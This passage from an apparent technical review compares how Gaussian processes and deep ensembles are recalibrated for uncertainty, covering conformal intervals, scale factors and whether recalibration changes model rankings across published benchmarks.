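Remapping did slightly better on the positions and clearly worse on the sizes, so its extra flexibility brought no consistent benefit here. However, ENCE measures only how well the standard deviations are calibrated, so it would not show an improvement in the shape of the predicted distribution.

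### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction targets the coverage of an interval directly and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. A common version works as follows:

1. Compute the absolute standardised error $|z_i|$ of each calibration point and sort these scores.
2. For coverage $p$, take the score with rank $(n+1)p$, rounded up, and call it $q$.
3. Give each new prediction the interval $\mu(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

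With the five scores 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3, the rank for an 80% interval is 4.8, which rounds up to 5, so $q$ is the fifth score, 3. A 90% interval would need a sixth score, so the method can only return an infinitely wide interval. Finite 90% intervals require at least 9 calibration points, and finite 99% intervals require at least 99.

The interval contains a new outcome with probability at least $p$ and, if no scores tie, at most $p+1/(n+1)$. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but it requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, and the guarantee follows by counting ranks. The condition fails if new inputs come from a different source or if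 an algorithm chooses them using earlier results.

The probability in the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new points. With any one calibration set of 100 points, the true coverage of a 90% interval typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of input separately, so a model can meet it by covering 99% of easy cases and 81% of equally common hard ones.

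### What stays fixed

A single factor leaves the mean and the accuracy unchanged and keeps the points in the same order of uncertainty. The other methods preserve only some of this:

| Method | Mean prediction | Order of points by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| $a\sigma+b$ | Unchanged | Unchanged if $a$ is positive |
| One factor per bin | Unchanged | Can reverse between bins |
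| Isotonic regression | Unchanged | Never reverses, but some points become tied |
| Quantile remapping | Can shift if errors are skewed or biased | Unchanged for Gaussian predictions |
| Conformal, standardised errors | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 at half of the inputs and 2 at the other half, but the model has them the wrong way round. With a large calibration set, the methods give these results:

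| Method | Bar where the error is 1 | Bar where the error is 2 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 2 | 1 | 2.33 |
| One factor | 2.92 | 1.46 | 2.14 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
| One factor per bin | 1 | 2 | 1.77 |

The single factor makes the average squared standardised error exactly 1, but the error bars are still wider for the group with the smaller errors, and a constant bar would score better. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the stated uncertainties, so it gives every prediction that same constant bar. Using a separate factor for each group fixes the problem only because the groups have different stated uncertainties. If the stated uncertainty had been 1.5 for both, no function of it could give them different error bars.

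In the 2023 molecular study, the recalibrated ensemble had this kind of fault on Transition1x. It still understated its uncertainty for low-energy molecules and overstated it for high-energy ones. Busk, Schmidt and colleagues explain that scaling can't correct this and suggest a recalibration function that also takes the predicted energy as an input. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) uses held-out data to fit a new variance function of the network's internal features. Its ensembles outperformed networks that learned mean and variance together, even with only 200 held-out points. Fitting a new variance function replaces the original error bars, so unlike rescaling, it can change how the points rank by uncertainty.

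Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, tested how well rescaling by a single factor repairs an ensemble's error bars. They trained ensembles of five networks on squared error and scored the error bars by relative log-likelihood, where 0% matches a constant error bar. Across nine benchmark datasets, rescaling raised the worst score from −4,120% to −52%, but eight of the nine ensembles still scored below zero. Rescaled ensembles whose networks also predicted a variance scored between 2% and 48%.

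Much of the remaining deficit may be due to chance. If every point is equally hard and the spread of the five ensemble members varies only by chance, even the best scale factor leaves a score of −33%. Adding members would reduce this variation.

### Why to recalibrate after averaging

Scaling each member's predicted variance doesn't change the other part of the ensemble variance, the spread of the members' means. In the earlier case with no noise and no shared error, this spread alone makes a five-member ensemble's error bars twice as wide as they should be, so shrinking the members' predicted variances can't fix them. A factor fitted to the combined prediction corrects both parts together.

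In classification with few data, *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* reports that calibrating after averaging could halve the expected calibration error of standard ensembles.

Some users need the individual members afterwards, for example to carry uncertainty through a further calculation. Kellner and Ceriotti first fit $s$ to the ensemble and then move each member's prediction towards or away from the ensemble mean:

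$$\mu_m \leftarrow \mu_* + s(\mu_m-\mu_*)$$

With $s=0.5$, predictions of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 become 1.05, 1.15, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is still 1.1, and the variance falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

A calibration set shows only the total error, so we can't use it to tell whether the noise estimate or the spread was wrong. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* warns that noise may be hard to separate from lack of knowledge after calibration.

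### Recalibrating a Gaussian process

The scale-factor formula isn't specific to neural networks. It can be applied to a GP by multiplying both the output scale and the noise variance by $s^2$, which leaves the mean predictions unchanged.

Allison, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) used this correction with 1,000 held-out points in *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*. Their GP predicts from the 400 training points nearest to the new input, and they choose its kernel settings with only 3,000 points. They prove that, as the training set grows, wrong kernel settings have less and less effect on accuracy, but calibration still depends on the assumed noise variance. If that variance is twice the true one, the average squared standardised error tends to 0.5, an error the correction removes exactly. On seven datasets with up to 1.6 million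 training points, the method beat the competing GP approximations on both accuracy and NLL in every case but one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration, because the methods also made different predictions.

One can also recalibrate a GP without holding out any training data, by setting $s^2$ to the average squared standardised leave-one-out error. In the earlier example with two outputs of 1, this gives a factor of 0.45, which brings the maximum likelihood error bar down to the actual error. Naslidnyk and colleagues' theory supports this choice for noise-free data, but misleading leave-one-out errors, such as those from closely paired points, would distort the factor.

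Christiansen, Rønne and Hammer (2024), in *Efficient ensemble uncertainty estimation in Gaussian Processes Regression*, recalibrated a GP that predicts the energies of gold clusters. They tuned the kernel amplitude and the noise on 25 validation structures, keeping the ratio of the two fixed so that the predictions didn't change. They also built an ensemble of GPs by adding random noise to the training energies, and tuned the amount of noise on the same structures. On 5,588 test structures, the ensemble's uncertainties were as well calibrated as those from the GP's own formula. Despite the similar calibration, the ensemble's uncertainties were more useful in a search for the most stable 20-atom cluster.

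Palmer and colleagues found a larger difference on their metal-impurity energies. They recalibrated a single GP and a bootstrap ensemble of 200 GPs with the $a\sigma+b$ method, using cross-validation errors, and both ended up close to calibrated on average. They then grouped the points by predicted uncertainty and plotted actual against predicted error, which should give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.905 for the ensemble but only 0.275 for the single GP. The single GP's fit had $a=0.23$ and $b=0.22$, so recalibration mostly replaced its uncertainty with a constant. For example, raw error bars of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.27 and 0.36.

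Changing the kernel settings can move the wide bars to different places. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, keep the mean of a GP trained in the usual way, but compute its error bars with different settings. For each quantile, they choose the settings and a multiplier so that the right share of calibration points falls below it, while keeping it as close to the mean as possible. They compared this with other methods on seven datasets. These are the average widths of the 95% intervals on four of them:

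| Dataset | Raw GP | Quantile remapping | Constant width | New kernel settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 7.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Concrete | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| Wine | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Kin8nm | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The raw GPs were badly underconfident. Remapping corrected most of that, but its intervals were about as wide as intervals of constant width, so the GPs' own variances seem to have added little information. The new kernel settings gave much narrower intervals with a similar calibration error, but that error measures the calibration of one-sided quantiles, not the coverage of the 95% intervals. On the two largest datasets, the new settings also had a worse NLL than remapping (3.6 compared with −1.3 on one of them), which suggests some of their intervals were too narrow.

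Capone and colleagues also give a conformal-style guarantee that the coverage of each quantile is within $1/(n+1)$ of its target. The standard conformal argument requires error bars that do not depend on the calibration outcomes, but this method uses those outcomes to choose its kernel settings. A separate test set is therefore still needed to check the coverage.

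## Does the ranking change once the models are recalibrated?

Recalibration can reverse a ranking of Gaussian processes (GPs) and deep ensembles, but often it doesn't. The outcome depends on how much of the original gap between the models came from the overall width of their error bars. Three comparisons report enough numbers to check this. Yang and Yee recalibrated their ensembles but not their GP. Kumar and Borovitskiy recalibrated both models, as did Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*. Yang and Yee advocate recalibrated ensembles, and Kumar and Borovitskiy propose a new family of GPs, while Dewolf and colleagues did not include a method of their own.

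### Six coefficients of a missile

Yang and Yee ran the noise-free aerodynamics program on a full grid of the five flow conditions and split the 9,800 points 8:1:1, so the validation and test sets had 980 points each.

They fitted a separate GP to each of the six coefficients. Of the kernels they tried, a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2 did best, with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for the squared exponential. Each network had seven hidden layers of 128 units and predicted all six coefficients at once. They built ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks, then fitted one scale factor per coefficient by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the validation points. Here are the published averages for the GP and the smallest ensemble:

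| | GP | Two networks, raw | Two networks, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AUCE | 0.150 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| ENCE | 0.256 | 0.206 | 0.159 |
| NLL | −2.653 | −4.145 | −4.145 |

Before recalibration, the two-member ensemble beat the GP on every measure, and recalibration extended its lead in calibration. The ranking changed for the larger ensembles, whose raw error bars were much too wide. The average scale factor fell from 0.77 with two members to 0.135 with sixteen. The GP's raw AUCE was about the same as the four-member ensemble's and lower than those of the eight- and sixteen-member ensembles. After recalibration, every ensemble had a lower AUCE than the GP on all six coefficients.

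The average factors don't show how widely the factors differed between coefficients. With two members, the factors for rolling moment and axial force were 1.01 and 1.06, so those error bars hardly needed correcting, while the factor for normal force was 0.55. With sixteen members, all six factors were below 0.2.

The table gives the same NLL before and after recalibration, which is almost certainly a mistake. Yang and Yee chose the recalibration factors to minimise the NLL, and the six factors for the two-member ensemble imply an average improvement of 0.11 nats per point on the validation set. They group NLL with RMSE as a measure of accuracy, so they may have carried over the raw value.

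The slip affects their advice on ensemble size. They report that the raw NLLs of the four ensembles barely differ, and they prefer the two-member ensemble because it trains fastest. But the factors for sixteen members imply a gain of 1.56 nats. If that gain carried over to the test points, the recalibrated sixteen-member ensemble would be more than a nat better than the two-member one.

### Recalibrating one model and not the other

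Yang and Yee did not recalibrate the GP because they regard it as already calibrated by its training, which minimises an NLL. However, the training NLL scores predictions made from only part of the data, and it gives the right scale only if the kernel suits the function. Yang and Yee could have tested their assumption by fitting a scale factor to the GP on the same 980 validation points. The factor would have been close to 1 if they were right.

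Kuleshov and colleagues compared their recalibrated models with deep ensembles on eight benchmark datasets but did not recalibrate the ensembles. The ensembles were often better calibrated than an ordinary network, but not as well as the recalibrated models. This result supports recalibration, but it can't show that the underlying models were better than the ensembles, because recalibration would probably have improved the ensembles too.

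It is unclear whether recalibration would have helped the missile GP, because its intervals covered too many outcomes even though its stated standard deviations roughly matched its errors in each bin. If the errors were Gaussian and every error bar were too wide by the same factor, an AUCE of 0.150 would mean the bars were about 1.55 times too wide. The ENCE would then be about 0.36 instead of 0.256, and the stated standard deviations would be too large in every bin.

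Heavy-tailed errors fit the pattern better. The earlier heavy-tailed example had an AUCE of 0.17, an ENCE of zero and a best scale factor of 1. If the GP's errors are like that, a single factor would leave its AUCE at 0.150, and Yang and Yee's decision not to rescale it did no harm. Heavy tails may be only part of the explanation, since the GP's ENCE of 0.256 means its stated standard deviations were off by about a quarter on average.

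Quantile remapping could correct the GP's coverage in either case. With 980 points to fit the remapping and 980 to test it, chance alone would leave any model with an AUCE of about 0.015. The GP would then have a lower AUCE than the recalibrated ensemble's 0.034, but the same remapping would bring the ensemble to about 0.015 too. The two models would therefore probably tie on AUCE if both got quantile remapping, but it is unknown which would do better if both got one factor.

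The ensemble's lead in accuracy is much safer, because its RMSE is less than half the GP's and a scale factor doesn't change the predictions. If both models had constant, correctly scaled error bars, this difference in RMSE would produce an NLL gap of 0.80 nats per point, over half of the raw gap of 1.49. To overtake the recalibrated ensemble on NLL, the GP would have to gain about 1.6 nats from a single scale factor. That would be possible only if its original error bars were about eight times too wide or 2.4 times too narrow, and neither fits the binned errors.

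The test points come from the same grid as the training points, which affects how far these results generalise. If the split was random, as such splits usually are, an interior test point has about a 99% chance of lying between two training points along at least one of the five axes. The study therefore tests interpolation at grid values, and neither model had to predict between those values or outside their range.

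The GP's scores in the kernel-tuning results are identical to its scores in the final comparison, so both seem to use the same data. If that data was the test set, choosing the kernel on it gave the GP a slight advantage, which makes the ensemble's lead in accuracy more convincing.

### A GP and an ensemble on sensor networks

Kumar and Borovitskiy compared the two methods on graphs, where each node is a sensor and links join related sensors. The sensors measure traffic speed in Los Angeles (METR-LA) and the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY), air quality in London (LAQN) and across the United States (PM2.5), and temperature in California on one day in each month of 2023. In each of these 16 settings, they hid 30% of the sensors, predicted their values from the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

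The GP's kernel gives linked sensors correlated values, and one learned parameter sets whether highly variable sensors have stronger or weaker links. The ensemble consists of five graph convolutional networks, each with a variance head. These networks combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. For both models, Kumar and Borovitskiy then multiplied all the variances by the factor that gave the lowest NLL. This factor is the square of the scale factor $s$, so values above 1 indicate overconfidence.

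| Data | Variance factor, GP | Variance factor, ensemble | Raw NLL, GP | Raw NLL, ensemble | Recalibrated NLL, GP | Recalibrated NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 1.14 | 2.73 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| PEMS-BAY | 1.09 | 2.49 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| LAQN | 1.20 | 9.97 | 1.47 | 5.42 | 1.42 | 1.91 |
| PM2.5 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.126 | 1.147 | 1.123 | 1.128 |
| California, mean of 12 months | 0.92 | 1.32 | 1.003 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.966 |

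Before recalibration, the ensemble had the lower average NLL in 7 of the 16 settings, all of them California months. After recalibration, it had the lower average in 11. The ranking reversed in METR-LA and in the California months of January, April and August. The ensemble was overconfident in every setting, so recalibration could improve it more than the GP.

Most of the leads are small. In January the recalibrated ensemble leads by 0.001 nats. On METR-LA the difference of 0.034 nats is not significant ($p=0.47$). Kumar and Borovitskiy don't report tests of the recalibrated scores for the other settings. On raw NLL, the ensemble was significantly better in four settings and significantly worse in six.

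#### Where the gap on METR-LA came from

The published scores allow a more exact account of the METR-LA reversal. With the best scale factor, the average squared standardised error is 1, so the NLL over $n$ points reduces to

$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(s\sigma_i)$$

The first term is 1.42. After recalibration, the model with the smaller error bars therefore wins, where "smaller" refers to the average logarithm. A constant bar equal to the RMSE would score $1.42 + \ln(\text{RMSE})$. A model can beat that score by making its bars narrow where its errors are small and wide where they are large. The raw NLL is then the sum of four parts:

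| Part of the NLL on METR-LA | GP | Ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Accuracy, $\ln(\text{RMSE})$ | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Varying the bars between points | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Wrong overall scale | +0.03 | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Raw NLL | 1.20 | 1.58 | +0.38 |

The ensemble was less accurate than the GP, with an RMSE of 0.92 compared with 0.85, but its error bars better reflected how hard each sensor was to predict. Before recalibration, it scored worse only because all its error bars were too narrow. Recalibration corrects this, and the ensemble then scores slightly better than the GP despite its lower accuracy.

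On LAQN the ensemble was much more overconfident, and recalibration didn't bring it level with the GP. Its NLL started 3.95 nats above the GP's. Recalibration lowered the ensemble's NLL by 3.51 nats and the GP's by 0.05, which left a gap of 0.49. With a constant error bar, an RMSE of 1.64 would give an NLL of 1.91, while the GP's RMSE was 1.04. So the ensemble's predictions were much less accurate, or its error bars were wide in the wrong places, or both. LAQN is also the smallest dataset, with about 36 sensors for training and 16 for testing.

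#### The factor came from the test data

Kumar and Borovitskiy fitted each factor on the test sensors. They present the recalibrated NLL as a diagnostic because a user would have to estimate the factor from other data. Fitting on the test set can only improve a model's score, and it helps more when the best factor varies a lot from one split to the next.

We can estimate this effect by giving each model one fixed factor for all 20 splits. If the published factors are averages over the splits, the ensemble would score 1.22 on METR-LA and the GP 1.20, putting the GP ahead again. The other three reversals would remain, so the ensemble's count would fall from 11 to 10. The METR-LA reversal therefore depends on refitting the factor for each test set, which nobody could do in practice.

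A second caveat concerns the choice of GP. The one in the table is the simplest version of the new family that learns its link parameter. The best version for each dataset beat the raw ensemble on all five datasets, counting California as one, by between 0.13 and 3.97 nats. Comparing the lowest recalibrated scores still leaves the GPs ahead everywhere except METR-LA:

| Data | Best recalibrated GP | Recalibrated ensemble |
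|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| PEMS-BAY | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| LAQN | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| PM2.5 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| California, mean of 12 months | 0.86 | 0.97 |

However, Kumar and Borovitskiy chose the best versions by their test scores but reported only one ensemble design. When they instead selected a version on separate validation sensors, its raw NLL was 0.98 on PM2.5 and 0.93 on the California data, still better than the recalibrated ensemble's. On the three smaller datasets, the selected version scored 0.23 to 0.28 nats worse than the best choice in hindsight, and also worse than a simple version fixed in advance.

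The ensemble also had less information. The GP predicted the value at a hidden sensor from the measured values at other sensors, while the networks received only two features per sensor, its variability and the logarithm of its number of links. A graph network that also used the neighbours' measured values might have made more accurate predictions, so these results are stronger evidence about this ensemble than about deep ensembles on graphs in general.

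The 20 splits on METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and LAQN divide a single snapshot of the network. They show how much the result depends on which sensors are hidden, but not whether it would hold on another day.

### Conformal intervals on eight datasets

Dewolf and colleagues compared 90% intervals from a GP and a five-member ensemble over 50 random splits of each dataset. The GP used a squared exponential kernel. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 64 units and an output for the variance. Both methods produced usable results on eight datasets. On the two largest, the GP exceeded the time limit and the ensemble's intervals were about a hundred times too wide.

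Dewolf and colleagues used half of the training data as a calibration set. Their conformal method measures how far outcomes fall outside or inside the raw intervals, then moves both ends of every interval by the same distance. A scale factor would move the ends of wide intervals further. The table gives the coverage before recalibration, and the average width and accuracy after it. Widths are in standard deviations of the output, and accuracy is measured by $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the predictions explain.

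| Dataset | Raw coverage, GP | Raw coverage, ensemble | Width, GP | Width, ensemble | $R^2$, GP | $R^2$, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 88.7% | 92.8% | 1.23 | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Naval | 78.2% | 99.5% | 0.29 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Turbine | 91.6% | 94.0% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Puma32H | 89.0% | 94.8% | 3.05 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Residential | 92.8% | 95.9% | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
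| Crime | 89.4% | 94.0% | 2.25 | 1.65 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Traffic | 86.7% | 88.4% | 2.85 | 2.57 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Star | 89.9% | 90.1% | 3.01 | 3.03 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Before recalibration, the GP's coverage was closer to 90% on five datasets and the ensemble's on two, with a tie on the Star data. Afterwards, both models had coverage close to 90% on almost every dataset, so the remaining difference was in interval width. Each model had the narrower intervals on four datasets, though the differences on Turbine and Star were only about 1%. The model with better coverage before recalibration had the narrower intervals afterwards on only three of the seven datasets where coverage hadn't tied.

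Accuracy was a much better predictor of the ranking after recalibration. The model with the higher $R^2$ had the narrower recalibrated intervals on six of seven datasets, excluding Turbine, where the two models were equally accurate. The exception was Residential, where the GP was slightly less accurate but had narrower intervals.

Raw coverage is misleading on Puma32H. The GP had learned very little about the function, but its 89.0% coverage looks much better than the ensemble's 94.8% because, like the climatological weather forecaster, it gave wide intervals that happened to contain the right share of outcomes. The recalibrated ensemble's intervals were about half as wide with the same coverage.

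The study's result on the Naval data is suspicious. The recalibrated GP covered only 85.9% of outcomes on average, which the conformal guarantee should rule out for random splits. A numerical or procedural problem probably affected those runs, but it is unlikely to change the ranking, because the ensemble's intervals were five times as wide as the GP's.

Recalibration also halved the data available to train the models. On Residential, the GP's intervals became 25% wider even though their coverage fell from 92.8% to 89.9%. With an unchanged model, lower coverage would have meant narrower intervals, so the extra width must come from the lost training data. When Dewolf and colleagues instead trained on 75% of the data and calibrated on 25%, the intervals of the methods they tested became 7% narrower on average, with about the same coverage. A large calibration set can therefore hurt a model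 that is already close to calibrated more than it helps, though a badly calibrated model usually needs the correction.

### When recalibration changes the winner

When recalibration uses one scale factor and models are ranked by NLL, the ranking reverses if rescaling improves the initially worse model more than the better one, by a margin larger than the raw gap between them. The ranking reversed on METR-LA, where the margin was 0.41 nats and the raw gap 0.38, but held on PEMS-BAY, where they were 0.27 and 0.36. Schäfer and colleagues make the related point that one factor can calibrate atomic energies and forces together if the only fault is the global scale of the energies.

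Rescaling each model's error bars by a single factor doesn't remove a gap in accuracy, as in the missile study. It also doesn't remove a gap in how well the error bars identify difficult points, and that gap can favour the model that looked worse before recalibration, as on METR-LA.

Recalibration can also widen the gap between methods, especially when the calibration and test data come from different sources. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares methods for estimating blood pressure from an optical pulse signal, and scores their intervals by width plus a penalty for missed outcomes. Recalibration usually helped deep ensembles less than networks with dropout, whose uncertainty estimates were weaker to begin with. But on one external dataset, two forms of recalibration made the scores of ensembles trained on squared error much worse, while ensembles trained on the NLL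 remained competitive.

Giving both models the same correction isn't always fair either, because a multiplier is a poor substitute for the noise term missing from an ensemble without variance heads. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), a benchmark on 22 datasets of drug properties, therefore matches the correction to the model. If a model supplies only a spread, the benchmark adds a constant noise variance, fitted by NLL on the calibration set. If it supplies a total standard deviation, the benchmark multiplies that by a factor.

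Suppose the noise variance is 1, and the variance across ensemble members is correctly 0.01 at half of the inputs and 0.09 at the other half. The total variances should then be 1.01 and 1.09. Adding a constant of 1 gives exactly these values, while multiplying by the best single factor gives 0.57 and 5.09, which is worse by 0.24 nats per point. A GP normally fits a noise variance during training, so if a comparison only rescales this ensemble, the GP could score better by up to that margin even if both models had learned the function equally well.

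## On what kinds of data is each method better calibrated?

On small datasets, Gaussian processes tend to have better coverage than deep ensembles when neither is recalibrated, and their error bars widen more dependably far from the training data. On large datasets, calibration depends mostly on how each model represents noise. Few studies test both methods on the same data, and most leave at least one of them unrecalibrated, so some of the reported differences would probably shrink or reverse if both were recalibrated.

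### Few points

Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, trained five-member ensembles of graph neural networks on eight molecular datasets. The members were trained on squared error, so the error bar was only the spread of their predictions, with no rescaling afterwards. The errors below are in units of the training outputs' standard deviation. The paper refers to AUCE as ECE.

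| Dataset | Training molecules | RMSE | Coverage of 90% intervals | AUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPV (solar cell efficiency) | 272 | 1.437 | 33.5% | 0.344 |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | 513 | 0.711 | 65.6% | 0.158 |
| ESOL (solubility) | 902 | 0.429 | 35.9% | 0.324 |
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 1,210 | 0.515 | 48.2% | 0.255 |
| CDK2 (enzyme inhibition) | 1,648 | 0.520 | 58.9% | 0.190 |
| Lipophilicity | 3,360 | 0.399 | 65.6% | 0.164 |
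| hERG (heart ion channel) | 6,690 | 0.447 | 54.3% | 0.225 |
| pKa (acidity) | 6,996 | 0.692 | 84.3% | 0.048 |

Every ensemble was overconfident, and larger training sets were only loosely associated with better calibration. The hERG ensemble had 25 times as many training molecules as the HOPV one, yet its 90% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes. A likely reason for the overconfidence is that most of these outputs are laboratory measurements, and an ensemble without variance heads has no term for measurement error.

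The two extreme rows have other causes. On HOPV, the ensemble's RMSE was above 1, so always predicting the mean value would have been more accurate. Averaging the members' predictions can't have caused this, so the members were at least as bad. A single network of the same basic design, trained with a different loss, reached an RMSE of 0.849 with 79.4% coverage, so the small dataset doesn't explain the failure by itself. On pKa, one of the five runs had an RMSE of 1.21, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for the others. Gruich and colleagues suspect that this run widened the average error bar and so produced the best coverage in the table.

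They fitted a GP on two of the datasets, again without recalibration:

| | BACE, GP | BACE, ensemble | CDK2, GP | CDK2, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.678 | 0.515 | 0.731 | 0.520 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.1% | 48.2% | 89.4% | 58.9% |
| AUCE | 0.072 | 0.255 | 0.032 | 0.190 |

The GP was far better calibrated but clearly less accurate, and its kernel can explain both. The kernel measures how many structural fragments two molecules share, as a fraction of the fragments found in either. If two molecules have 40 different fragments between them and share 30, their similarity is 0.75, whether or not those fragments affect the property being predicted. Variation that such a kernel can't capture is counted in the fitted noise variance. The GP then predicts poorly, but its error bars have about the right average width.

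Recalibration would probably remove most of the GP's advantage here. If the ensembles' errors were Gaussian and their error bars too narrow by a constant factor, the coverage figures would imply widening the bars by factors of about 2.5 on BACE and 2.0 on CDK2. Both methods' intervals would then have about 90% coverage. If each method's intervals had constant width, the ensembles' would be 24% narrower than the GP's on BACE and 29% narrower on CDK2, because their errors are smaller by the same proportions.

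Gruich and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses a network's prediction as the GP's prior mean and the network's own uncertainty as its prior variance. The hybrid's RMSE was 0.511 on BACE and 0.584 on CDK2, much better than the plain GP's, but its coverage fell to 66.1% and 49.0% because the network's overconfidence carried over into the hybrid.

Two sets of enzyme inhibitors provide little evidence about small datasets in general, and none about small protein datasets, for example. The earlier comparison by Dewolf and colleagues gave a similar result for raw coverage, although its ensembles had variance heads and mostly covered too many outcomes instead of too few. Whether an ensemble trained on little data is over- or underconfident therefore seems to depend heavily on its training loss.

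### Many points

As observations accumulate, uncertainty about the function shrinks and noise makes up most of the error. A basic GP assumes the same noise variance at every input, which then becomes a handicap if the noise actually varies. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 at half of the inputs and 2 at the other half, and a GP and an ensemble have both learned the function perfectly. The GP's best single estimate of the noise standard deviation is 1.46.

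| | Coverage of 90% intervals, quiet half | Coverage, noisy half | Overall coverage | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP with one noise variance | nearly 100% | 77% | 88% | 1.80 |
| Correct variance heads | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.42 |

The GP's overall coverage looks fine, but its intervals are wrong everywhere. Rescaling can't help, because 1.46 is already the best constant. An ensemble with good variance heads should therefore do better on large datasets with uneven noise. If the noise is even or absent, the ensemble loses this advantage, and calibration depends on how well each model fits the function.

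Direct tests on large datasets are scarce because an exact GP needs much more computation as the dataset grows. Recalibrated ensembles did better on the missile surrogates, which had 7,840 training points. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) reports a larger test on 45,730 computer-generated protein structures, 80% of them used for training. The models predicted a quantity between 0 and 21 ångströms from nine physical and chemical features.

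Its GPs were deep GPs, which feed the output of one layer of GPs into the next. The result is generally not a GP, so the formulas for ordinary GPs don't apply. One was a standard deep GP, which is trained on an approximation to the marginal likelihood. The other, a deep sigma point process, replaces random sampling between the layers with a few learned points and trains directly on the density of each output, much as ensemble members do. None of the models was recalibrated.

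| Model | Mean absolute error | AUCE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | 3.425 | 0.132 | 3.412 |
| Deep sigma point process | 4.016 | 0.026 | 2.985 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.525 | 0.112 | 3.387 |

The deep sigma point process was by far the best calibrated. Its close relative, the deep GP, was the worst calibrated and clearly overconfident, so having GPs inside the model didn't ensure calibration. Extra layers didn't help the sigma point process on these data, where its NLL tended to rise with depth.

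The ensemble and the deep GP both had a worse NLL than a baseline that spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 21 for every protein, which scores $\ln 21 = 3.04$ whatever the outcomes are. The ensemble had apparently learned very little, since its mean absolute error was also above 5.25, the error from always predicting the midpoint if the outputs were spread evenly over the range.

The deep GP's problem looks easier to fix. If its errors were Gaussian, its RMSE would be about 4.29, and a constant error bar of that width would give an NLL of 2.88, better than the sigma point process achieved. Heavier tails would weaken that estimate, but rescaling could plausibly change which of these two models has the better NLL. Rescaling would help the ensemble little, since a constant error bar matched to its errors would give an NLL of about 3.35.

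### Graphs

Kumar and Borovitskiy's experiments on sensor networks did not show whether ensembles would do better if their neural networks received the values measured at neighbouring sensors. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, gave the neural networks those values on PEMS, a benchmark of traffic speeds on a road network. They compared a GP with a five-member ensemble whose members had variance heads, and recalibrated neither.

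| Model | RMSE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian for every node | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| One graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.6 | 2.39 |
| GP on the graph | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline, but its error bars were so narrow that its NLL was one nat worse. With a constant error bar of the right width, the ensemble's NLL would have been about $1.37+\ln(13.6/16.4)=1.18$. So about 1.21 nats of its 1.41-nat deficit against the GP came from its error bars, and 0.20 from its lower accuracy. The same calculation for the GP gives 0.98, which matches its actual score. The GP's error bars widened sensibly away from the measured nodes, but its NLL was no better than a constant bar of the right width would have given.

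Five networks improved so little on one because they gave nearly identical predictions. Vieira and colleagues found the same pattern on other graph datasets. These are the results for regression, where their calibration error is twice the area between the coverage curve and the ideal line, so roughly twice the AUCE:

| Dataset | NLL, one network | NLL, five | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, five |
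|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9, 5% sample | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

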